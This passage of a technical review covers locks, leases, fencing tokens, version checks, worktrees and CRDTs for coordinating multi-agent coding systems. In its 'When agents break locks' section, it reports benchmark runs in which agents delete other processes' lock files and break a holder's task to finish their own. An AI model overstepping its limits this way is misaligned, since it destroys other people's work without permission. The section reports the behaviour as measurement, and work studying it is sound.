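The grab-order rule required even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left fork first. This amounts to a lock order, because when both kinds of agent are at the table, the forks can be numbered so that every agent takes its lower-numbered fork first. With five agents, the rule produced the most meals of any method but distributed them least evenly.

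A single round of messages failed, probably because all the agents announced their plans at once and couldn't revise them before acting. With three rounds, they could settle who would go first. Agents made the move they had announced 76% of the time. The extra rounds took four to five times as many model calls, while a rule in the instructions required almost no extra computation. The advice to predict the neighbors' moves also suggested waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab at once, so it is less of a test of reasoning than it sounds.

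The samples are small. Zero deadlocks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, and GPT-5.2's results can't be distinguished from random play. Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, decides the outcome. Ruling out capability is too strong, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini differed clearly under the same protocol, and only Gemini was tested on most of the variations. Llama was also tested with one round of messages and deadlocked in 93.3% of those runs. All five models date from 2025, and their successors may do better. The case for a grab order depends less on the model, because the order prevents circular wait whenever every agent follows it.

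### Leases and fencing tokens

An agent that crashes while holding a lock would block everyone else forever, so lock services often grant a lease, which is a lock that expires after a set time unless the holder renews it. Kleppmann (2016) warns that a holder that has paused rather than crashed may resume after its lease expires and act as if it still held the lock. Kleppmann's examples are conventional programs that stall for up to several minutes during garbage collection, but an agent can spend that long on ordinary reasoning.

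A fencing token guards against late writes from an agent whose lease has expired. The token is a number that the lock service raises each time it grants the lease. The holder sends its token with every request, and the storage system rejects any request whose token is lower than the highest it has received. For example, two agents each want to add an entry to a configuration file, and a lease lasts 60 seconds. Using the numbers from Kleppmann's example, the first agent receives token 33 but stalls until its lease expires. The second agent then receives token 34 and writes to the file. When the first agent resumes and sends its write with token 33, the storage system rejects it.

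1. At 0 seconds agent A gets the lease with token 33, reads the file and begins to reason about its change.
2. At 60 seconds the lease expires. Agent A's model is still generating text and has no way to notice.
3. At 62 seconds agent B gets the lease with token 34 and reads the file.
4. At 80 seconds agent B writes the file with its new entry, using token 34. The storage system accepts it.
5. At 95 seconds agent A writes its own version, using token 33. The storage system has already seen 34 and rejects it.

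Without the tokens, agent A would have erased agent B's entry. Agent A could also have prevented this by checking its lease just before writing, but such a check may not help if the program pauses between the check and the write, or if the network delays the request. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which data packets took about 90 seconds to arrive.

Reads need tokens as well. Suppose agent A's write had arrived at 70 seconds, between agent B's read and write. If only writes carried tokens, the storage system would have received no token higher than 33, so it would have accepted agent A's version, and agent B would then have overwritten it. Kleppmann asks for a token on every access, so agent B's read would already have raised the highest token on record to 34, and the storage system would have rejected agent A's write.

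Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, applies the method to coding agents under the heading "A lease is not write authority". When a lease expires, the scheduler may give the work to another agent while the first is still running. The check therefore has to happen where the change takes effect, for example at the branch that receives the code. Checking earlier in the scheduler doesn't help, because its record of which agents are active is already wrong. Many systems that agents write to cannot accept a token. Jarmak allows for a gateway in front of them that checks it, but this helps only if agents cannot bypass the gateway. The lock service must also survive failures, and Jarmak considers one durable database sufficient for a modest number of agents.

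*LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol through which agents operate laboratory instruments, lets an agent take an exclusive lease on an instrument. While it holds the lease, no other agent may submit tasks that change the instrument's state. Each new lease grant increases a counter, and the instrument rejects tasks submitted under an earlier grant. An agent that requests a busy instrument is told who holds the lease and when it ends, so it can queue. The emergency stop works without a lease.

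A token can only stop requests that arrive late. If an agent orders supplies and its lease expires a moment later, the order still stands. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) therefore never treats a new token as evidence that the previous holder's action did not happen. Before ordering again, the next agent has to check whether the first order went through.

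The length of a lease is hard to choose when one reasoning step may take five seconds or five minutes. A short lease can expire while a healthy agent is still working, and a long one keeps other agents waiting for one that has crashed. The tool layer could renew the lease while the model reasons, but a renewal would then show only that the tool layer was working, and the agent could still be stuck.

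### When agents break locks

Agents may also remove locks that belong to others. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ordinary tasks on machines where another program was already using something they needed. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, in three coding tools. In cases involving a lock or a reservation, 54.5% of runs ended with the agent's task done and the holder's task broken. The rate ranged from 31% to 73% across combinations of model and tool.

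In one run, Git refused an operation because another process held its lock file, index.lock. The agent said it would clear the lock file and try again, then deleted it while the other process was still working. Deleting a lock file is the right repair when its owner has crashed, but the file's existence doesn't show whether that has happened. If any agent can delete a lock, it works only when the agents choose to wait. The agents in these runs had the privileges to break every lock and nobody to ask for approval. The rates measure what agents do under those conditions, and Xie and colleagues warn against reading them as the frequency of real incidents.

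In *LeaseGuard*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use software between the agent and the system to decide whether an action can go ahead. The software records which agent holds each resource and checks whether that agent is still healthy. It blocks destructive actions by any other agent without explicit permission, and suggests an alternative where possible. In 60 conflict scenarios with two small models, agents instructed to protect existing work still destroyed the holder's task in 73.3% of runs. With LeaseGuard this fell to zero, and the agents still completed 91.7% of their tasks.

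A plain lock that only made agents take turns did no better than no protection. That result was built into the experiment, which replayed the same chosen actions in both conditions, but the lock does have a real limit, because it controls only when an agent may delete something, not whether it may. LeaseGuard let another agent destroy a healthy task if the task failed to renew its lease in time. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the holder's health before giving its resource away. Their program also can't stop an agent that has direct access to a privileged command line.

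### Locks at Cursor and in Anthropic's C compiler project

Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort by preventing duplicate work from locks that protect correctness, whose failure may cause data loss. Two large coding projects in 2026 used locks mainly for the first purpose, to stop agents from picking the same task.

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran large numbers of agents on single projects, including an attempt to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), reports that the agents began as equals and coordinated through a shared file, where each checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task, but agents held it too long or didn't release it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to take it when they already had it, and some changed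 the file without taking it.

Even when the locking worked, twenty agents achieved the throughput of two or three. If each agent needs the lock for a share *s* of its working time, at most 1/*s* agents can work at full speed. A limit of two or three therefore implies that each agent needed the lock for roughly a third to a half of its working time, which is plausible if agents reasoned about what to do next while holding it.

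Lin's follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the throughput at that of one to three agents and adds that more prompting didn't help. In DPBench, by contrast, one paragraph of instructions ended the deadlocks. The results may differ because of who operated the locks. The DPBench software blocked agents from taking a fork in use and put both forks back after a meal, so agents only had to choose an order. Cursor's agents had to take, respect and release the lock themselves. It is better to leave those steps to the tool layer, which performs them automatically.

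Cursor then replaced the lock with version checks, so that a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents remained confused and kept to small, safe changes. The work progressed when planner agents assigned tasks to worker agents, which did not coordinate with one another and eventually each had their own copy of the code. Tools such as Git still used locks internally, and at one stage many agents running the same Git command at once slowed each other down.

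*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, 2026) describes an Anthropic project that kept its locks. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, producing about 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions for just under $20,000. Each agent worked in its own copy of the repository and locked a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, with a name such as parse_if_statement.txt.

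UT Austin's *Parallel subagents*, a set of lecture slides, describes a simplified version of the claim. The agent commits the claim file to its own copy of the repository, pulls the others' changes, and pushes the result to the shared repository. If another agent has already claimed the task, the two files conflict and the later agent has to choose another task. When an agent finishes its task, it merges its work, deletes the claim and pushes again. Git thus determines which agent came first, so the agents don't have to. On a single machine, the slides suggest creating a directory instead, since the operating system lets only one agent create a directory with a given name.

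These claims reserve tasks but don't lock files, so any agent can still edit any file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but Carlini reports that the agents could usually resolve them. The scheme as described has no expiry for claims, so if a session died, its task would stay reserved until someone deleted the claim file.

The approach stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. They all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. The claim files did not prevent this, perhaps because agents can give the same bug different names. Carlini solved the problem by changing the test so that each agent hit a different bug.

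## Checking for changes before each write

Cursor replaced its lock with version checks, a form of optimistic concurrency control. Just before the system accepts an agent's result, it checks that nothing the agent relied on has changed. If something has, the system rejects the result and the agent has to try again. Without locks, a slow or crashed agent doesn't hold up the others, but agents sometimes lose work.

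### Read, validate, write

Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, pointed out that locks may be necessary only in the worst case. If two programs each keep picking one of *n* items at random, they pick the same item only about once in *n* transactions, yet a locking system makes them take a lock every time. Kung and Robinson instead divided a transaction into three phases:

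1. In the read phase, the transaction reads whatever it needs and makes its changes on private copies. The system records its read set and write set.
2. In the validation phase, the system goes through every transaction that has committed since this one began. If any of them wrote an item in this one's read set, validation fails. The system then discards the private copies and restarts the transaction.
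3. In the write phase, which only a successful transaction reaches, the private copies replace the originals.

In the simplest version, only one transaction at a time may validate and write. The run is then serializable in the order the transactions committed. In the hospital rota example, suppose the transaction that removes Alice commits first. The other transaction read Alice's row, which has since changed, so it fails validation. It restarts, finds only one doctor on call and leaves the rota unchanged.

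Kung and Robinson expected the read phase to take far longer than validation and writing, so that transactions would rarely queue to validate. Agents fit this assumption very well, because their read phase includes all their inference, while validation and writing take milliseconds. But the method also assumes that conflicts are rare. In Kung and Robinson's main example, two programs insert entries into an index with 10,000 pages at its lowest level, and the chance that one insertion invalidates the other is below 0.07%. Each insertion touches only a few pages. Agents read much more, so conflicts among them are more likely.

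The method also needs private copies, which a live cluster can't provide. There, the system can only check each write as the agent makes it, and this gives a weaker guarantee. Suppose an agent reads a configuration file and then updates two programs to match it. If another agent changes the configuration between the two updates, the check stops the second update. The first update is already in place and matches the old configuration, so the agent has to correct it.

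### Version numbers and If-Match

Many systems check for changes using version numbers. Each item has a number that goes up with every change. An agent receives this number when it reads the item and sends it back with its write. The system makes the change only if the number still matches the current one, and it does the comparison and the write in a single atomic step called compare-and-set.

Suppose the account from the first example holds 100 at version 7, and both agents read it. The refunds agent writes 120, expecting version 7. The system accepts this and raises the version to 8. The payments agent then writes 130, also expecting version 7, and the system rejects it. The payments agent reads the balance again, finds 120 at version 8, and writes 150. If the system compared the version numbers in one step and wrote the balance in another, both agents could pass the comparison before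 either wrote, and the payments agent could still overwrite the refund.

The web has had the same mechanism for decades. As http.dev's *If-Match* explains, a server can label the current version of a page or record with an entity tag, or ETag. A program that wants to change the record sends the tag back in a field called If-Match. If the tag no longer matches the current version, the server refuses the change with error 412, "Precondition Failed".

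After this error, resending the request with the old tag fails every time. If the agent's tool fetches the new tag and resends the old text, the server accepts it and overwrites the other agent's change. The tool has to show the model the new content before the model writes again. Khan tested a wrapper that had a similar flaw. It refreshed the server's record of what an agent had read, but left the old text in the model's context. The data ended up as corrupted as with no checks.

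If-Match also protects a record only if the server enforces it. Participants in a mailing-list discussion with Strauss pointed out that most servers don't support the field, so a program can't rely on it. *HTTP Profile for Conditional Updates to Shared Resource State (Agentic State Transfer)* (Jurkovikj, 2026) proposes stricter rules for servers that agents share. A server must refuse any request to change protected data if the request has no tag. Changes made by other routes, such as background jobs, migrations and administrators' tools, must go through the same atomic check. When a record has several views, such as a web page and a data record for the same article, each view may have its own tag, and the web page's tag doesn't reliably show whether the data record has changed. The server must therefore designate one complete view whose tag is used for the check.

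### Changes to items the agent only read

A version check on the item being written prevents lost updates, but it doesn't detect changes to other items that the agent read. Khan gives an example with four agents fixing a bug in the web framework Django. Two of them, one writing a migration script and the other writing tests, read version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. A third agent then switches the description to SQLite, creating version 4. The first two save their work in their own documents. Nobody else has changed those documents, so the version checks on them pass, even though both are written for the wrong database.

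If-Match has this limitation because the tag belongs to the item the agent is changing. To catch the stale description, the system has to check everything the agent has read, as Kung and Robinson's validation does.

For the two agents on the Kubernetes cluster, a check on the target alone would have accepted every write, since nobody else changed geo before the repair agent did, and geo-canary was new. If the system instead checked each agent's whole read set, and the list of deployments had its own version number, it would accept geo-canary at 6.1 seconds, because geo still had the image that the canary agent read. At 8.2 seconds it would reject the repair agent's first correction, because the list had gained an entry since the agent read it. The repair agent would then list the deployments again, find four faulty ones, and repair them all. Two-phase locking led to a deadlock in the same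 situation.

The check detects a new deployment only if the list of deployments has its own version number. If the system tracks only the individual deployments, it misses the new one, a problem known as a phantom. S-Bus has this gap because it records which documents an agent has read but not which searches it has made.

### What repeated attempts cost

Suppose the system rejects each full attempt with probability *p*, independently of earlier attempts, and let *E* be the expected number of attempts. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability *p* it fails and has to start over, with *E* more attempts to expect. Therefore *E* = 1 + *pE*, which gives

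*E* = 1/(1 − *p*).

An agent needs two attempts on average if the system rejects half of all attempts, and ten if it rejects 90%. If the rejection rate is *p*, the chance of success within *K* attempts is 1 − *p*^*K*.

If others change the agent's *k* items at random moments, *p* is the chance of a stale read given earlier, 1 − exp(−*krT*). The expected number of attempts is exp(*krT*), which grows exponentially with the length of the task. With 20 files that each change once an hour, a five-minute task takes 5.3 attempts on average, or about 26 minutes. A ten-minute task takes 28 attempts, or more than four and a half hours. *Concurrency Control in Database Systems* (2018) describes how long database transactions are also more likely to fail, because more other transactions commit while they run.

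Shorter attempts save a lot of time. If the agent divides its five-minute task into five one-minute parts, rereads the files for each part and has each one checked separately, each part takes 1.4 attempts on average and the whole task takes about seven minutes. But no single check then covers the whole task, so a change between two parts can leave them inconsistent. Correcting rejected work is also usually faster than starting over.

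Khan measured *p* in the worst case, with all agents competing to write one document. The first two columns of the table give these measurements, and the other columns are calculated from the formulas.

| Agents | Attempts rejected | Attempts per accepted write | Accepted within 5 attempts | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 67.6% | 3.1 | 86% | 8 |
| 8 | 79.0% | 4.8 | 69% | 13 |
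| 16 | 86.9% | 7.6 | 50% | 22 |
| 32 | 87.0% | 7.7 | 50% | 22 |
| 64 | 74.7% | 4.0 | 77% | 11 |

S-Bus stops after five attempts by default, which is too few for 16 agents writing to one document. Khan attributes the lower rate with 64 agents to a queue inside the server that spaced out their writes.

Attempts aren't really independent. If *n* agents read the same version and write at the same moment, exactly one succeeds and the others must retry. If they keep retrying at the same time, they need *n* + (*n* − 1) + … + 1 = *n*(*n* + 1)/2 attempts in total for each to get one write accepted, which is 10 attempts for four agents and 136 for sixteen. Khan also expects conflicts among real agents to come in bursts, and recommends allowing at least twice as many attempts as the formula gives.

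### Starvation and livelock

Optimistic control can't deadlock, because agents hold no locks. But it can cause starvation, in which the system keeps rejecting one agent while others succeed. Slow agents are most at risk. Suppose an agent needs five minutes to revise a file that faster agents change once a minute on average. Its chance of getting five minutes without a change is exp(−5), or 0.7%. It would need 148 attempts on average, which would take more than twelve hours.

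Kung and Robinson suggested counting each transaction's failures. When one has failed too often, the system restarts it and lets no other transaction commit until it finishes, in effect locking the whole database for writing. This is acceptable when a transaction takes milliseconds, but with agents it would keep all the others from committing for minutes. Khan recommends that an agent that has used up its attempts wait for longer and longer periods and then start a fresh session. Waiting spreads out agents that collide by chance, but it does little to help a slow agent if the fast ones carry on as before.

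Version checks never block every agent at once, because the system rejects a write only after it has accepted another agent's. But the accepted writes may still achieve nothing. Suppose one agent is told to indent a file with tabs and another to indent it with spaces. Each finds that the file has changed, rereads it, and converts it back. Both write from the latest version, so their writes pass the check and the cycle can continue forever. This is called livelock, and to end it someone has to change one of the agents' instructions.

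### STORM: checking every file an agent has read

*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that applies version checks to coding agents in one shared folder. A manager agent divides up the work, assigns each engineer agent its own files, reviews the results and commits them. The engineers may read any file, and sometimes they have to edit one outside their assignment.

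They read and write through an editing tool, which records the version of every file an agent reads. Call this record *S*. The system accepts a write only if

*v*<sub>observed</sub>(*g*) = *v*<sub>current</sub>(*g*) for every file *g* in *S*.

Every file the agent has read must still be at the version it saw, whether or not the file matters to this write.

A rejected agent receives the current text of the file it was trying to change. If another agent has changed that file, the reply also shows what is different since the rejected agent last read it. The reply lists any other files that have changed and how far their version numbers have moved, so the agent knows which ones to reread. STORM then briefly locks the target file for the rejected agent, so that two agents can't keep invalidating each other's edits. STORM uses this lock only after a conflict. The lock doesn't cover the other files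 in *S*, so a change to one of them can still cause another rejection.

Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a benchmark of 16 Python repositories whose designers removed the working code but kept the tests. The agents had to rewrite the code. They compared STORM, which used up to four engineers, with a single agent and with four engineers in separate worktrees, which are private copies that the system merges at the end. The mean score averages the percentage of tests passed in each repository. The pooled score is the percentage of tests passed across all repositories, so large repositories dominate it.

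| Model | Score | One agent | Separate worktrees | STORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | mean | 66.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |
| | pooled | 20.7 | 24.6 | 46.2 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | mean | 75.3 | 57.4 | 70.5 |
| | pooled | 34.0 | 16.7 | 61.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | mean | 65.2 | 44.0 | 63.2 |
| | pooled | 26.8 | 18.5 | 32.3 |

STORM beat separate worktrees with every model, but with Qwen and DeepSeek its mean score was lower than the single agent's. In each case, one repository accounts for the whole shortfall. Working alone, DeepSeek passed 99.7% of the tests for chardet, a library that detects text encodings, but it passed only 1.3% under STORM. Qwen fell from 98.8% to zero on jinja, a template library. (The paper lists identical cost and time for that jinja run and the one with worktrees, which may be a copying error.) With only 16 repositories, a drop that large in one of them lowers the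 mean by about six points.

Some of STORM's gains came from comments rather than version checks. Engineers had to write a short comment above every block they changed, giving their name and the purpose of the change. Without these comments, the mean score with Sonnet fell from 82.5 to 70.9, so they account for about three-fifths of STORM's lead over worktrees. STORM also did more work than the single agent. With Sonnet, the 16 repositories cost $292 for STORM, $212 for worktrees and $66 for the single agent. The comparison with worktrees is therefore fairer, though it too combines the effect of the checks with that of seeing other agents' code as they write it.

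Raising the limit from two engineers to eight increased the mean score with Sonnet from 71.3 to 87.1 and the cost from $199 to $429. Conflicts also increased. The manager accepted 81% of the changes it reviewed when the limit was four engineers, but only 67% when it was eight.

Because STORM tracks whole files, it rejects an edit even if another agent changed an unrelated function in the same file, so files that every agent has to edit become bottlenecks. Agents can also write files with shell commands, which STORM detects only afterwards. It presumably misses reads through the shell, which would be a serious gap for agents that read files mainly that way. Many of the remaining failures came from writes that had passed the check. For example, two engineers made incompatible changes to one file even though each had seen the latest version.

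### S-Bus: reconstructing what agents have read

S-Bus applies a similar rule to documents that agents fetch over the web. Each request for a document includes the agent's name, and the server logs the document and its version, so agents don't have to declare what they have read. When an agent writes, the server checks the log and rejects the write if any document the agent has fetched has changed since.

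With the checks on, none of the 638 accepted writes in the data-pipeline experiment relied on an outdated document, compared with 92% without the checks. The server rejected about 15 writes per trial, and the agents reread the documents and tried again. Every agent eventually committed its work.

Khan also tested the check under heavy contention, with many agents writing to the same documents. Of 472,750 attempts, the servers rejected 427,308, or 90%, and they never accepted a write that they should have rejected. The tests covered S-Bus, PostgreSQL in serializable mode and Redis, a fast data store with its own form of version check. With eight or more agents, the three systems' rejection rates agreed to within one percentage point. An ordinary database can therefore make this check just as reliably if something tells it what each agent has read. S-Bus's contribution is to supply that record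 automatically. (Khan also verified its rules with a model checker.)

The server has to keep each read in an agent's log for as long as the text from that read remains in the agent's context. Only 26.1% of the agents' references to shared documents came with a request in the same step, so a server that cleared the log after every step would miss most of what the agent was using.

Khan's results were much worse when several agents wrote to one shared text. In 180 trials, four agents worked on a single document, such as an investment plan, a patient record or the design of a programming interface. In half of the trials, the last write replaced the others, and 25% of the agents' contributions survived. In the other half, the server rejected outdated writes and the agents tried again, and 53% survived. A language-model judge found contradictions in 85.6% of the final documents without version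 checks and in 100% of those with them.

Khan explains that retrying preserved contributions that contradicted each other. One agent set the portfolio's share of equities at 65%, another set it at 60%, and both figures stayed in the document. Last-write-wins had removed some contradictions by deleting one agent's work. Nobody has compared the judge's ratings of these documents with human ratings, but the result is plausible. The check makes an agent read the latest text before it writes, but the agent still has to remove whatever its own contribution contradicts. GPT-4o-mini, the model in these trials, evidently left such text in place.

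In a related experiment with 999 runs on a single shared document, giving every agent the latest version seemed to increase corruption. The judge found corrupted results in 40.6% of runs where every agent read the latest version, compared with 29.1% where one agent worked from an old copy. According to Khan, agents that saw the same text all proposed the same fix, while the agent with the old copy worked on something else. Khan recommends S-Bus when each agent has its own document, and taking turns when agents share one.

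## Dividing the work, separate copies and merging

Giving each agent its own document, as Khan advises, requires no locks or version checks if the agents are independent. Two agents cannot interfere with each other if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. The precedence graph then has no arrow between them, and running them in either order gives the same result as running them together. Few tasks divide this cleanly. For the rest, agents can work on separate copies and merge them later, or keep their data in a form that can always be merged.

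### Owning files

A one-way dependency is easy to handle. If a billing agent reads what an orders agent writes, but the orders agent needs nothing from billing, the billing agent can run second. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, build this rule into a system called CAID. A manager agent works out which parts of a program depend on which, and assigns a part to an engineer agent only after the team has finished and merged everything that part depends on. The manager assigns files that depend on each other to the same engineer.

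The manager has to predict which files each task will involve, and it often gets this wrong. Although STORM's manager tries to keep engineers' files separate, Liu and colleagues estimate that 21.7% of first-round tasks overlapped with another engineer's files when the limit was four engineers, and 35.1% when it was eight. Such overlap may have lowered the pass rate in Geng and Neubig's runs on simpy, a simulation library. With four engineers, each worked on different files, and the result passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight, the manager gave several engineers different functions in the same file, and only 44.3% of the tests passed. Chance may explain part of the difference, since two CAID runs on another library passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests.

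Some work is discovered only after the agents have started, like the Linux kernel bug that all of Carlini's agents tried to fix at once. To give each agent a different bug, Carlini used the agents' compiler for a random selection of the kernel's files and GCC, an established compiler, for the rest. This division still missed some bugs, because certain pairs of files failed together although each worked on its own.

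Hall (2026), in *AI agent collisions*, recommends assigning agents interfaces rather than files. If one agent changes the format of a web service's replies and another changes the page that displays them, both are working on the same interface, though in different files. One agent should own the interface, and work that relies on it should wait until it is settled. An agent that finds it needs to change something another agent owns should stop and ask.

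### Worktrees and a merge that breaks the program

Coding agents commonly get private copies through Git worktrees, which *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) calls the cornerstone of parallel agent work. Each agent has its own folder and branch (a separate line of changes), while Git stores a single history for all of them. Agents can't see each other's unfinished edits, and creating a worktree takes almost no time or disk space.

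When an agent finishes, Git merges its branch into another by comparing both with their common ancestor, the version from which they started. If only one branch has changed a passage, Git takes that change. If both have changed the same passage in different ways, Git reports a conflict. Git compares only the text, so a merge can succeed even when the combined program doesn't work.

For example, suppose a shop's program defines a function net_price in pricing.py, and only checkout.py uses it.

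1. Agents A and B each start from this version in their own worktree.
2. Agent A renames the function to price_before_tax, searches for other uses of the old name and updates checkout.py. All tests pass.
3. Agent B adds a new file, report.py, which uses net_price. All tests pass.
4. Git merges the two branches. Agent A changed pricing.py and checkout.py, and agent B only added report.py, so there is no conflict.

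The merged program contains these lines:

```python
# pricing.py, from agent A
def price_before_tax(order):
    return sum(item.price for item in order)

# checkout.py, from agent A
from pricing import price_before_tax

# report.py, from agent B
from pricing import net_price   # fails: this name no longer exists
```

Python reports the error only when something loads report.py. In a language such as Java, the compiler would catch it earlier. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes textual conflicts, which stop the merge, from build conflicts, which stop the merged program from compiling. In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles but does the wrong thing.

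*Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example of a semantic conflict. One agent speeds up a price lookup by keeping a copy of each price in memory, and makes the existing update function delete the copy when it changes that price. Another agent adds a function that updates many prices at once, directly in the database. After the merge, a customer looks up a price of 100, the new function lowers it to 80, and the next lookup still returns 100 because the copy was not deleted. A compiler would not catch the error, since every name in the merged code is defined.

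A merge without conflicts can still lose one agent's work. In one case from *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for cooperating coding agents, one agent added functions to a module and the other rewrote a class in the same region. The merge reported no conflicts, but the added functions were gone. One of the agents had mentioned a two-way merge, which may explain the loss. A two-way merge doesn't use the common ancestor, so it can't distinguish a passage that one side added from one that the other side deleted.

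### Comparison with snapshot isolation

A worktree gives an agent roughly the same guarantee as snapshot isolation, because the agent works from a fixed copy and the merge checks only for colliding writes. Both therefore allow write skew, and the rename is an example. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the program would have worked, because B would have seen the new name or A would have found report.py and updated it.

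Git's guarantee is weaker in one respect. Snapshot isolation rejects the later of two transactions that changed the same item, while Git combines two versions of a file if the changes are in different places. Suppose the hospital kept its rota in a text file, with Alice and Bob several lines apart. If one agent removed Alice and another removed Bob, Git would merge both changes and leave nobody on call. Snapshot isolation would reject the second change if it treated the file as one item. Database branches have a similar problem. Dolt, an SQL database with Git-style branches, merges tables cell by cell, so it would also accept both removals if each doctor had a separate row.

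To prevent such errors, a system can check what each agent has read, as STORM does, or test the combined program before accepting the merge, though tests catch only the errors they cover. Agents in separate worktrees still share a machine, and Hall points out that they may also share a development database, a test environment or a cloud account.

### How often merges fail

Xu and colleagues, whose count of overlapping pull requests is cited earlier, also took one pair of simultaneously open pull requests from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge each pair. Git could test 716 of the pairs. Textual conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products. The two groups come from different repositories, so the products themselves may not cause the difference. Only 0.5% of all simultaneous pairs involved different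 products.

About 42% of the conflicts involved more than competing edits to the same passage. Typically, one agent had changed a file that the other deleted, or both had created a file with the same name but different contents. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025, so they provide little evidence about newer models.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) tested 107,026 pull requests from agents against their target branches and found textual conflicts in 27.67%. The study excluded pull requests that developers had already merged, because Git doesn't record conflicts resolved before a merge, so the rate among all pull requests may be lower. Small changes conflicted less often: the rate was about 10% for pull requests with a median of 2 changed lines and nearly 30% for those with a median of 25, then levelled off at about a third for larger ones.

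A list of conflicts may not be enough to resolve them. In an example from *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents wrote parts of the same class. One stored students, courses and scores as lists, and the other stored them as dictionaries, which look up entries by key. The merged code passed 30 of 31 tests when the merging agent had the full specification, but only 2 when it had just a report of the conflicts.

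Conflicts that Git can't detect are harder to count. Xia and colleagues count a test as showing a conflict only if it passes with each agent's change alone and fails with both together. They found 417 pairs of accepted changes to the web framework Django that touched a common file, and had agents redo the two tasks in each pair separately from the same starting point. Only one of 834 runs produced such a failure. Their earlier count was much higher because they had run fewer tests on the separate changes than on the merged code, and so blamed the merge for errors that one change caused on its own.

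In a further test, a script renamed one of 12 Django functions, added a required argument or changed the type of its result, while an agent wrote code that used the old version. The combined code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%), although a short message about the finished change rescued 82% of the runs. Neither this failure rate nor the one for accepted changes describes ordinary work. The scripted changes were meant to break the agent's code, while the accepted changes had already been through review and the selection excluded pairs whose original versions conflicted textually. Measuring the everyday rate would require records of parallel work before anyone reviews or repairs it.

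### Do worktrees beat instructions to stay apart?

Yang and colleagues cite CAID as evidence that isolation matters. On PaperBench, where agents write code to reproduce a research paper and a language model grades it, agents scored 63.3% with isolation and 55.5% without it, while a single agent scored 57.2%. The agents without isolation shared a folder, but the manager gave them separate files and warned them not to interfere with each other. Geng and Neubig ran the same comparison on Commit0-Lite, the set of 16 Python libraries on which Liu and colleagues later tested STORM.

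| Study and benchmark | Model | One agent | Shared folder with instructions | Separate worktrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, PaperBench | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 |
| Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 |

The studies' results are closer than they appear from the headline figures. On the one benchmark where both studies compared worktrees with instructions, worktrees were 3.0 points ahead in one and 1.6 points behind in the other. A single library can produce a gap of that size. Geng and Neubig's significance tests compare worktrees only with the single agent, so they don't show that worktrees beat instructions.

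Worktrees did worse than a single agent in Liu and colleagues' tests because of two libraries. On chardet, the pass rate fell from 99.7% with one agent to 0.3% with worktrees, and on pyjwt it fell from 100% to 5.8%. Across the other 14 libraries, worktrees averaged 72.5% and the single agent 61.7%. On PaperBench, worktrees also scored higher than the single agent with Sonnet, 72.7 to 68.7, but Liu and colleagues didn't test instructions there.

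The benchmarks probably account for much of the remaining difference. Commit0-Lite comes with a file structure, so a manager can divide the files sensibly and instructions work fairly well. The agents also have to fit their code into a tightly connected library, which makes merging harder. On the libraries that Liu and colleagues rated as most interconnected, agents in worktrees scored 36.3%, compared with 59.5% for a single agent. PaperBench has no such structure, so the manager has to invent a plan. Agents in a shared folder get in each other's way, while those in worktrees can each write new files that merge easily.

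The two studies may also have merged work at different times. CAID's manager merges each engineer's work as soon as it is ready and updates the worktrees, while Liu and colleagues describe merging after the engineers finish. Merging more often gives the copies less time to diverge.

Separate copies also didn't make the work faster. With Sonnet 4.5 on Commit0-Lite, CAID averaged 1,583 seconds per library, compared with 693 for a single agent, and cost about four times as much. Geng and Neubig note that the engineers worked in parallel, but CAID still merged and tested their work one piece at a time.

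### Data that always merges

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) is a data structure that lets each agent change its own copy without waiting for the others, then merge the copies without conflicts. The merge must give the same result in any order and with any grouping, and merging the same copy a second time must change nothing. Copies that have received the same changes are then identical.

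A counter that only goes up is a simple example. Within the counter, each agent has its own entry, which only that agent may raise. To merge two copies, the system takes the larger value of each entry. The total is the sum of the entries.

Suppose the payments agent and the refunds agent make their two deposits this way. The account starts at 100, and the counter records what each agent has added.

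| Step | Payments agent's copy | Refunds agent's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Each agent makes its deposit | (30, 0) | (0, 20) |
| The copies merge | (30, 20) | (30, 20) |

Both copies now give a balance of 100 + 30 + 20 = 150, so neither deposit is lost. If the network delivers the same copy again, the balance stays the same, because the merge keeps the larger of the two entries and both are 30. Adding the entries would have counted the deposit twice.

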